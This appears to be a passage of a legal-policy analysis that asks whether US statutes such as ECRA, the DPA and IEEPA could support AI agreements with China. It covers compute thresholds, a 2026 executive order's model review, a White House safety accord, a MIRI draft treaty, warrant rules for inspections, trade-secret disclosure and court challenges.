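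The center looked like a weaker partner by November 2026. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign government would have less reason to trust American test results if it thought the White House could influence them.

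### What an agreement could take from this work

Common test methods would be the easiest part. NIST already has the authority to develop them and recent examples to build on. In July 2026 it introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

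A good test often has to stay partly secret, because developers could train a model on questions they had seen, and a rival government might learn something from a detailed test of chemical weapons knowledge. Without sharing questions, the United States and China could agree on the subjects and the scoring rules, and each could write its own questions. They could start in the international standards committee on AI, where both already take part.

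Sharing test results is harder because they may reveal trade secrets. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent in its testing agreement and name the governments that may see the results. CAISI needs no such consent for an open-weight model. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by downloading them and running them on its own servers.

NIST could probably contribute most by defining compute thresholds. A common estimate of the calculation in a training run is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, that gives:

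6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just below the 10^26 threshold in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. Suppose the developer then uses 10 percent more compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes. The total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, so the duty to report depends on whether the later stage counts.

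Thresholds for data centers have a similar problem. An H200 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold BIS proposed equals about 100,000 H200s on the 16-bit measure but about 50,000 on the 8-bit one. The owner of 70,000 would have to report only if the 8-bit measure were used.

NIST could write rules for counting training compute with its foreign counterparts and revise them as training methods change. The threshold is a political choice, so governments would do better to keep it in the agreement. Neither the rules nor the threshold would bind an American company until another agency put them into a regulation, license or contract.

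### The June 2 order and its unpublished framework

The administration has mostly given the job of reviewing new models to other agencies. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, Trump directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary review. It works like this:

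1. The NSA director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

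A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

NIST has only an advisory role. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the framework. The NSA director does not have to consult NIST about which models are covered. The order does not cite a specific statute for any of this and hardly needs one, since it instructs federal agencies and invites companies to take part. NIST can give this advice under its ordinary power to help other agencies.

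The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). A coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

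The secrecy limits the framework's usefulness for an international agreement. The United States might share classified tests with close allies, but China could not judge whether an American review was strict. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so an agreement on biological or other dangers would need different tests.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

The signed order rejects the "FDA for AI" model, providing that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Some officials had earlier used that comparison to describe the planned review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

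*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, called "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. On this account, a developer that has seen these events cannot treat the government's next request as optional.

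The think tank also worries that, without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to grant that power and require disclosure and judicial review.

The administration had already rejected this description in June, when the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The vice president later praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

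The administration has the better legal case. The order's disclaimer applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce claimed to act under ECRA when it imposed the export controls on Anthropic that the think tank calls a "stark contradiction" of the order. A developer that released a model without using the framework would break no law unless Commerce had sent it a letter too.

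The Center for American Progress is more persuasive about how companies will behave, though its evidence comes from two developers over one summer. An ordinary licensing system would at least give a developer published criteria and a decision it could appeal. The order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review was delayed could not use it to demand an answer.

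### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text calls for four layers of protection: controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from unintentionally hacking into systems.

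The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines for each company. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
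| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also "internal," so six companies could each adopt different ones. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm that would profit from stricter rules, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). NIST could help with the last two problems. It could write a common standard under § 278h-1, and it already runs a program that accredits testing laboratories.

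However, the reported terms give NIST and CAISI no role. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the national cyber director run the working group on the Accord, while a defense undersecretary is building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Those reports could be used in a channel for sharing incident information with China. But a Pentagon system might be an awkward source of information for a foreign rival, and companies may hesitate to describe their failures if they expect the reports to go abroad.

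The Accord also leaves out some important companies, including Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed, but they were not among the five developers in CAISI's 2024 and May 2026 announcements. A president who promised another country both testing and audits could not assume that every large American developer had agreed to either.

### What would make a voluntary promise enforceable

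Trump called the Accord "morally binding." It creates no new legal duties and has no basis in statute, so a company would not break the law merely by missing a deadline. To make the promise enforceable, the government would have to tie it to an existing legal duty.

A government contract is the most direct way to make a voluntary commitment enforceable. An agency could buy AI services on the condition that the developer pass an annual audit, and end the contract if the developer didn't pass. A developer that falsely certified that it had passed could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. However, developers can avoid these terms by turning down federal business.

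Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company's deceptive public claims without an AI-specific law, and has already done so against companies such as DoNotPay, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out. A developer that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would be an obvious target. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so the agency should know what the companies promised. But the FTC could not use its authority over deceptive claims against a developer that openly announced it was leaving the Accord.

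Criminal enforcement adds some indirect pressure. Under guidance announced on December 3, federal prosecutors will consider independent testing and controls on AI agents when they assess a company's compliance program, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Poor controls alone would not be a crime, but a company that had them might be treated more harshly after committing one.

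BIS could also require an audit as a condition of an export license, if the audit had some connection to the export. None of these methods would bind a developer that sold nothing to the government, needed no license and openly withdrew from its promises. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

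## A sample compute agreement tested clause by clause

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of an agreement that would stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new technical body would run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, but their draft has exact numbers and deadlines, so we can check whether American officials could meet them under the five statutes.

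### Sixteen chips and a two-year training run

The draft's main limits are:

- **Training.** No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
- **Approval.** Anyone who plans a run above 10^22 operations must report it first, with all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
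- **Chips.** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility. Each government has 120 days to register these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and must update the register every 90 days.
- **Transfers.** Governments must give 14 days' notice before chips change hands, even within one country, and the technical body must approve.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. They draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues estimate that they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. A small company with two servers could therefore train a model for a week without telling anyone. At the same speed per chip, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach the ban in under three hours.

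These limits are far stricter than anything the US government has proposed. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 started at 10^26 operations, 100 times the 10^24 level at which the MIRI draft bans training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their agreement. It begins with a joint declaration, then adds secure channels between officials, advance notice of major training runs and confidential lists of data centers. A modest agreement in the same spirit could have three clauses:

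1. Members coordinate their licensing of advanced chips for export to agreed third countries.
2. Each government makes its developers report training runs above 10^26 operations before they start, and tells the other members how many such runs to expect.
3. Each government notifies the others within three days when it learns of a serious AI incident.

### Both agreements against the six obligations

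| Obligation | MIRI draft | Modest agreement | Best existing statute, and what it permits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chip exports | Refuse sales to nonmembers; track sales among members | Coordinate licensing | ECRA: license requirements, conditions and denials, including for many foreign-made chips | For the draft, power over sales inside the United States; for the modest agreement, very little |
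| Count and locate chips | Register clusters above 16 H100s; move small ones into monitored sites | No duty | DPA section 705: reports from owners | Power to move chips or hold up a domestic sale |
| Report large training runs | Report and get approval above 10^22 operations | Report above 10^26 | DPA section 705: reports before and during training | For the draft, power to make a developer wait for approval; for the modest agreement, a final rule |
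| Cap training | Ban runs above 10^24 | No duty | DPA section 708: a voluntary agreement among developers. IEEPA: limits on foreign customers | Power to order an American company to stop |
| Admit inspectors | Permanent monitoring, plus special inspections on 24 hours' notice | No duty | DPA section 705: visits by American officials | Authority for foreign inspectors, and a procedure for getting warrants |
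| Share incidents and test results | Give models to the technical body for testing; send all its information to both capitals | Notify others of known incidents | NIST's statutes: voluntary testing and cooperation with foreign agencies | For the draft, power to demand models; for both, clear permission to share company secrets |

A president could carry out most of the modest agreement without Congress. BIS could coordinate export licensing under ECRA and revive its 2024 proposal for training reports. The incident clause needs no new reporting authority because it covers only information the government already has. If it required notice of every serious incident, the United States would need authority to make all developers report them, and none of the five statutes clearly provides it.

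The reporting clause is the least secure because the DPA keeps expiring. But section 705, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." BIS could cite those words if a developer refused to report during a lapse. The developer could answer that section 705 also expires, and that the two-year extension expired with it. Another defense statute, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, grants nearly the same power, but only for administering certain chapters of defense law, so it would be a poor substitute.

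Several parts of the MIRI draft lack a basis in existing US law. The cap on training, the inspections and the transfer of company data have the least support. The draft's limits also cover military data centers, though with gentler inspections for sensitive sites, so a binding version would probably also conflict with the bar on limiting American armaments.

### A cap on training at home

The draft bars each member from permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to train above the limit of 10^24 operations. If a company in Texas started a run of 3 × 10^24 operations on its own chips, the United States would break the agreement as soon as the run passed the limit, though the company would have broken no American law. Officials could ask the company to stop, but none of the five statutes clearly authorizes them to order it to stop.

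Scher and colleagues point to two cases in which the United States restricted private industry to meet an international commitment. Congress passed an act to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention after the United States joined it, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Both are good precedents for the policy, but Congress passed a new law each time, which suggests that a training cap would need one too.

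A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the DPA could replace a legal cap only if few organizations could exceed the cap. Reaching the draft's limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 16 H100s running for two years. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $560,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million on the same assumptions. The government might persuade every developer able to spend that much on one model to sign, but the number of such developers will grow as computing gets cheaper.

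Federal contracts might reach further. The Procurement Act lets the president set policies for government purchasing, and courts generally require only that those policies have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. LawAI suggests that contracts could bar contractors from doing business with companies that ignore AI safety conditions. The big cloud providers sell to the government, so such a clause could stop them from renting chips to anyone who planned to exceed the cap. LawAI calls the idea "novel and aggressive" but thinks it would probably hold up in court.

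That seems optimistic. In 2021 President Biden relied on the same act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement. A limit on how contractors' customers use computers has even less to do with efficient purchasing. It also would not apply to a developer that owned its chips and sold nothing to the government.

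Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is perhaps the closest thing in existing law to a power to switch off a data center. In a war or declared national emergency, it lets the president shut down radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. LawAI notes that the definition of these devices could arguably include most of the computers used to develop AI. But the devices must be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, and Congress was presumably thinking of radio beacons that could guide enemy aircraft. No president has used the power, and LawAI thinks one is unlikely to use it for AI.

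The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. The compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, so without the ban, a run below the cap could eventually produce a dangerous model. Even a new statute imposing this ban might not survive a First Amendment challenge. According to LawAI, courts have held that source code can be protected speech, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. A ban on publishing better training methods would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form, since researchers describe such methods in ordinary prose as well as code.

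### Inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975, Bill Barlow, who owned an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho, refused to let a federal safety inspector look around without a warrant. The workplace safety statute authorized inspections without requiring a warrant, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that the Constitution required one.

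The government could get an administrative warrant without evidence that Barlow had broken a rule. A judge can issue one if a neutral inspection plan has selected the business. Officials can skip the warrant only in a few heavily regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels. Data centers have no comparable history of close regulation.

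Section 705 of the DPA, like the statute in Barlow's case, authorizes inspections but sets out no procedure for warrants. BIS could probably fill that gap for American inspectors by publishing a neutral plan for choosing data centers and asking a judge for a warrant when an owner refused an inspection. Section 705 also doesn't plainly cover foreign inspectors, and a warrant would not solve that problem.

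Congress supplied what was missing for chemical plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. An inspection by the convention's international staff, the Technical Secretariat, goes through these steps:

1. American officials ask the owner for consent, which the owner can withhold for any reason or none.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government seeks an administrative warrant. It must show, among other things, that the plant has to report under the convention and that the Secretariat chose it by the agreed procedure. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly.
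3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another member country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
4. Anyone who willfully blocks an authorized inspection breaks the law.

The act also limits what inspectors can do. Most plants face no more than one routine inspection a year. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine prices, personnel files or research data, and chemical samples may not go to a foreign laboratory. The president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This power made the act easier for Congress to accept. But the convention gives members no general right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach.

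The MIRI draft requires permanent monitoring of every registered cluster, possibly with inspectors on site, and access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection. During those hours, officials from another member country could search people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas the chemical weapons act generally excludes departing staff and their cars from inspections. If American law required probable cause for a challenge inspection of a data center, as it does for a chemical plant, a judge might find the evidence insufficient, and the United States would then miss the 24-hour deadline.

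Under the draft, the United States and China must both approve each challenge inspection, so American officials could take the evidence to a judge before agreeing to one and veto any inspection they could not lawfully carry out. If they used the veto often, though, China would have little reason to trust the arrangement.

For permanent monitoring, Scher and colleagues cite the federal inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. Those inspectors work under statutes that make federal approval or inspection a condition of doing business. Congress could impose a similar condition on large data centers, and courts might then treat them more like mines than hotels. Until it does, the government could get permanent access only with the owner's consent or, in some cases, by making access a condition of something the owner wants, such as a license.

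Congress was also slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States joined in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the act until October 1998. An executive order then assigned the Commerce Department to write rules and carry out warrants, according to the preamble to the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. President Clinton signed that order in June 1999, more than two years after the United States joined. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find, register and consolidate their chips, with inspections during that period, so Congress would need to pass the law before the agreement took effect.

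### Giving company data to another government

The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. China would therefore receive the American chip register and each developer's training reports. The draft also requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and forbids them to take data out of a training site, but these protections are hard to reconcile with the body's duty to share everything.

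Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a federal official commits a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential statistics "to any extent not authorized by law." In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own rule can authorize disclosure only if it rests on a power that Congress granted. A president's lawyers might argue that a binding executive agreement is itself a law that authorizes disclosure, but *Chrysler* weighs against that argument. A nonbinding agreement would be even weaker authority.

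A company asking a court to stop the transfer is a more realistic risk than the prosecution of officials who follow orders. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove that an official knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. If a company did sue, the statutes that the government would use to collect the data may give it two ways to respond.

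Section 705 of the DPA protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, or that the president considers confidential. The government may disclose it only if the president determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense." A president could make that finding if China had to provide equally detailed information in return, since the Pentagon would gain a count of Chinese chips. The finding would be much harder to defend if China's data were vague or late. It would probably also provide the authorization that the Trade Secrets Act requires.

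ECRA's rule, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, is more ambiguous. It restricts "public disclosure," and a confidential transfer to another government is arguably not public. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, an opinion on ECRA's predecessor, took that view of transfers to other federal agencies. But ECRA expressly provides for sharing with federal agencies, Congress and Congress's audit office, and does not mention foreign governments. A court could infer that Congress left them out on purpose. Even if ECRA does not forbid the transfer, the Trade Secrets Act requires some law that permits it. The commerce secretary would therefore be wise to find that disclosure is in the national interest, as ECRA requires for a public release.

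Congress avoided this argument for chemical weapons. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section provides that information "shall be disclosed" to the Technical Secretariat or other member countries in accordance with the convention. A related provision gives companies some protection against leaks. It imposes sanctions for at least ten years on international staff whose actions make the United States liable for a tort or for taking private property, and on foreign companies that knowingly help them leak American business secrets.

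The modest agreement needs much less. Its reporting clause requires only the number of planned runs, which the government could give without naming a developer. But if the number rose from zero to one in a quarter when only one American laboratory was building a huge data center, Chinese officials could easily guess whose run it was. The government could reduce this risk by reporting once a year or giving a range. For incidents, it could describe the failure without naming the developer, or get the developer's consent in advance through CAISI's testing agreements.

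### LawAI's answer after the events of 2026

While Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force, LawAI asked a similar question about domestic regulation. It asked whether existing law could support "AI Oversight", a system that would track and license both the hardware for advanced AI and the creation of models, and license the models' release. LawAI deliberately included far-fetched uses of existing authorities, such as suing a developer under the chemical weapons act for "knowingly" helping someone make a weapon. Even so, its short answer was that existing law could not support the whole system.

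LawAI rated how likely the government was to use each authority but declined to estimate how any use would fare in court. The events of 2026 mainly changed the likelihood of use. LawAI had thought very aggressive uses of the DPA unlikely because recent administrations had been hesitant, but the Pentagon then threatened to use the act to force Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude. LawAI had also expected new uses of export controls, and in June the Commerce Department used them to take two models off the market. An administration willing to act first and defend itself later can evidently do more with these statutes than LawAI expected.

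The June order is the best evidence against LawAI's conclusion, because for 18 days the government had something close to a license requirement for releasing a model. But a full licensing system would also have to cover domestic use by Americans and published open-weight models, and export controls generally do not cover either. BIS's November rule on overseas data centers extended hardware licensing, but only abroad.

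Oversight had already become harder in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and ended the only mandatory reports on training runs. The tariff ruling also made it harder by giving companies a recent precedent against reading an emergency statute broadly.

LawAI's answer therefore still holds, especially for creating models. An American developer with enough chips needs no federal permission to start a training run a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft would allow.

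## How commitments based on these statutes fare in court

A president who wants to keep a promise that no statute clearly supports can stretch an old statute and wait for someone to sue. Many such lawsuits would fail before a judge decided whether the president had exceeded the authority the statute gives. The plaintiff must have an injury that courts recognize, sue in the right court, and bring a claim that Congress has not ruled out. Even a plaintiff that wins may get relief only for itself.

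### Who can sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could repair. A chipmaker can show this easily if BIS refuses it a license, as can a developer that has to file reports.

Customers can sometimes sue too. MLex reported that Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relied on its contractual right to use Fable. The government could have answered that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, chose to switch the model off for everyone. According to TechRadar, Legion alleged in its complaint that Anthropic had acted only because the government commanded it to. Legion had a helpful precedent in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of California rules that applied only to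 carmakers, because the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales.

An essay in Lawfare argues that companies and states can sue over the 25 percent payment on Nvidia's chip sales to China. A state would need to have been injured itself, for example by paying the charge, as the states in the tariff case were.

It is much harder to sue a president for abandoning a commitment. Suppose the United States agreed with a partner country to deny chips to a third country, then began granting licenses. Chipmakers would benefit and have little reason to sue. A citizen who feared dangerous AI would also struggle to sue, because courts don't count a complaint shared by everyone as an injury. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the government arrest more immigrants, even though they said the policy cost them money. The partner country could protest,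 but American courts presume that international agreements give private parties no enforceable rights, and a nonbinding instrument creates no legal duty.

Conservation groups came close to overcoming these obstacles in the 1980s. In 1984 Japan agreed to stop commercial whaling by 1988. In return, the United States agreed not to trigger sanctions by certifying that Japan was undermining international whaling limits. The groups argued that a statute required the certification, and they had standing because their members watched and studied whales. They lost 5 to 4 in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) because the Court read the statute as leaving the commerce secretary a choice. A group trying to enforce an AI commitment would have to find a statute that left officials no choice, and ECRA, the DPA and IEEPA mostly list things the president may do.

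### Which court hears the case

A plaintiff that files in the wrong court can lose without a ruling on the merits, as the two businesses that brought the Washington tariff case did. Most challenges to an AI order under ECRA, the DPA or IEEPA would start in a federal district court.

A chipmaker with a CHIPS Act award would usually have to take a dispute over money to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages for a broken contract but generally cannot order the government to keep performing it. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court let the government stop paying teacher-training grants during a lawsuit, partly because the case probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

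### How ECRA limits lawsuits

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final one. It also lets a court set aside an action that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious," which usually means the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that didn't fit the evidence.

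Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking and judicial review provisions do not apply to functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore issue a chip rule without asking for comments, and a company cannot sue merely because the bureau had little evidence for it.

Two kinds of claims survive:

- **Constitutional claims.** Courts don't assume that Congress has barred these unless it says so clearly, and section 4821 does not mention them.
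- **Claims that officials acted beyond their statutory power.** Lawyers call these *ultra vires* claims.

An ultra vires claim is much harder to win than an ordinary claim that an agency misread a statute. The challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and violated a clear and mandatory limit. FedEx brought an ultra vires claim against the export rules in 2019. It argued that it could not know what was in every package, and alleged that the rules were so onerous that it had to drop some foreign customers or risk penalties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the company in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), and FedEx lost again on appeal.

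In 2022, the same appeals court heard a case brought by Esquel, a Chinese textile group, after BIS put one of its subsidiaries on the Entity List over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The court thought ECRA probably permits export restrictions on foreign entities that violate human rights, and it refused to suspend the listing. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared ultra vires claims, the kind Esquel had brought, to a Hail Mary pass because they rarely succeed.

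Under this standard, a judge who thought that using Fable was not an export could still have upheld the June order if Commerce's contrary reading was not plainly wrong. Anthropic would have needed to show that Commerce had crossed a clear limit. The public notice process in section 4817 of ECRA may be the best candidate, but the letter also cited the military intelligence rule, which has no such process.

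Anthropic might have done better with a constitutional claim. Just Security noted that some observers suspected the government had singled the company out over its dispute with the Pentagon. If Anthropic could have proved that Commerce was punishing it for its speech, section 4821 would not have blocked the case. But Commerce had a specific reason, the reported jailbreak, and it lifted the order within three weeks.

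A company can also break an export rule and challenge BIS's authority when the government tries to punish it. In a criminal trial, the judge would have to decide what the statute means, but few executives would risk 20 years in prison to get that ruling. Civil fines are a smaller risk, but BIS imposes them through its own hearings. Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court required the securities regulator to seek fraud penalties in federal court, where a jury is available. An exporter facing a civil fine could demand the same. The government would reply that export controls resemble matters such as tariffs and immigration, for which *Jarkesy* left exceptions.

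### Review under the other statutes

| Statute | Must the agency ask for public comment? | Can a court review its reasoning under the APA? |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA | No | No |
| DPA | Yes, for at least 30 days, unless the matter is urgent | Yes |
| IEEPA | Usually, but agencies often claim the foreign affairs exception | Yes, for an agency's decision |
| CHIPS Act | Generally not for grants and contracts | Sometimes, though contract claims for money go to the claims court |
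| NIST's statutes | Generally not for voluntary guidance | Rarely, because guidance imposes no duty |

The DPA has its own procedural section, which replaces the APA's rulemaking requirements but leaves judicial review in place. If BIS revived its 2024 proposal on training reports, a developer could argue in court that the 10^26 threshold was arbitrary or that BIS had ignored the cost of reporting, and BIS would need to answer with evidence.

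The APA does not apply to the president personally, so a plaintiff usually sues the agency that carries out the president's order. This matters most under IEEPA, where the president declares the emergency and an agency writes the detailed rules. A court could use the APA to review the Commerce Department's rule on cloud customers, but the emergency declaration behind it would be much harder to challenge.

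### The foreign affairs exception

The APA's comment requirement does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a "military or foreign affairs function." In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Peña* (1994), the appeals court in Washington applied this exception to a rule that recognized Mexican truck drivers' licenses, because the rule only carried out a US agreement with Mexico. A rule that copied an AI agreement's reporting threshold would have a good claim to the exception, but the claim would be weaker if the rule went further than the agreement.

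Some courts apply the Administrative Procedure Act's foreign affairs exception only if the agency shows that public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences." Otherwise, almost any rule that affected foreigners could skip public comment. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the US border are a foreign affairs function. His declaration would cover most AI export rules, but courts decide for themselves what the exception means.

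The exception has limited value for AI. BIS doesn't need it for rules under ECRA, and it may not excuse an agency from the DPA's separate 30-day comment period. It would mainly help with rules under IEEPA, where it lets an agency skip public comment but doesn't stop a court from reviewing the rule afterward.

### Deference after Loper Bright

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect choices that Congress expressly left to the agency, and the DPA often leaves a good deal of choice through phrases such as "necessary or appropriate."

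Treasury has already lost an IEEPA case over whether software counts as property. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court held that the parts of the program nobody could alter or control were not "property," because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The court did not defer to Treasury's broader definition.

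A developer could use the case to argue that IEEPA does not cover open weights, since nobody can take them back once people have downloaded them. The comparison is imperfect because a developer may keep a copyright in the files and attach a license to them.

*Loper Bright* may matter least under ECRA. The Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's judicial review section, and section 4821 exempts actions under ECRA from that section. BIS can therefore argue that a court hearing an ultra vires claim should ask only whether the agency's reading of the statute was plainly wrong.

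### The major questions doctrine

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to shift power plants away from coal because the EPA lacked "clear congressional authorization" for such a large change. A year later, the Court rejected President Biden's cancellation of student loans on similar grounds. Venable expects courts to require a clear statement from Congress when the executive claims to have found a power in an old statute, the power is economically and politically significant, and Congress has previously declined to grant it.

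A cap on domestic training under the DPA's allocations power would have two of the three features, because the act dates from 1950 and the cap could cost the AI industry many billions of dollars. It would also have the third if Congress had already considered and rejected a cap. A duty to report training runs is much safer, because it costs little and section 705 plainly authorizes the government to collect information. Chip export licenses are safer still, since Congress has authorized export licensing for decades.

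The June order falls somewhere in between. It took a major product off the market, and the remote access bills show that Congress was still considering whether to grant the power. But ECRA dates from 2018 and requires officials to identify and control emerging technologies, so Commerce did not have to find authority over a new subject in an old law.

The government would also argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs or emergencies. Justice Kavanaugh made the foreign affairs argument in a 2025 concurrence and again in his tariff dissent. In his view, Congress usually intends to give presidents wide discretion in national security and foreign policy, so a court that demands more specific wording defeats that intent. The government would similarly argue that Congress words emergency statutes broadly on purpose because it can't predict the next emergency.

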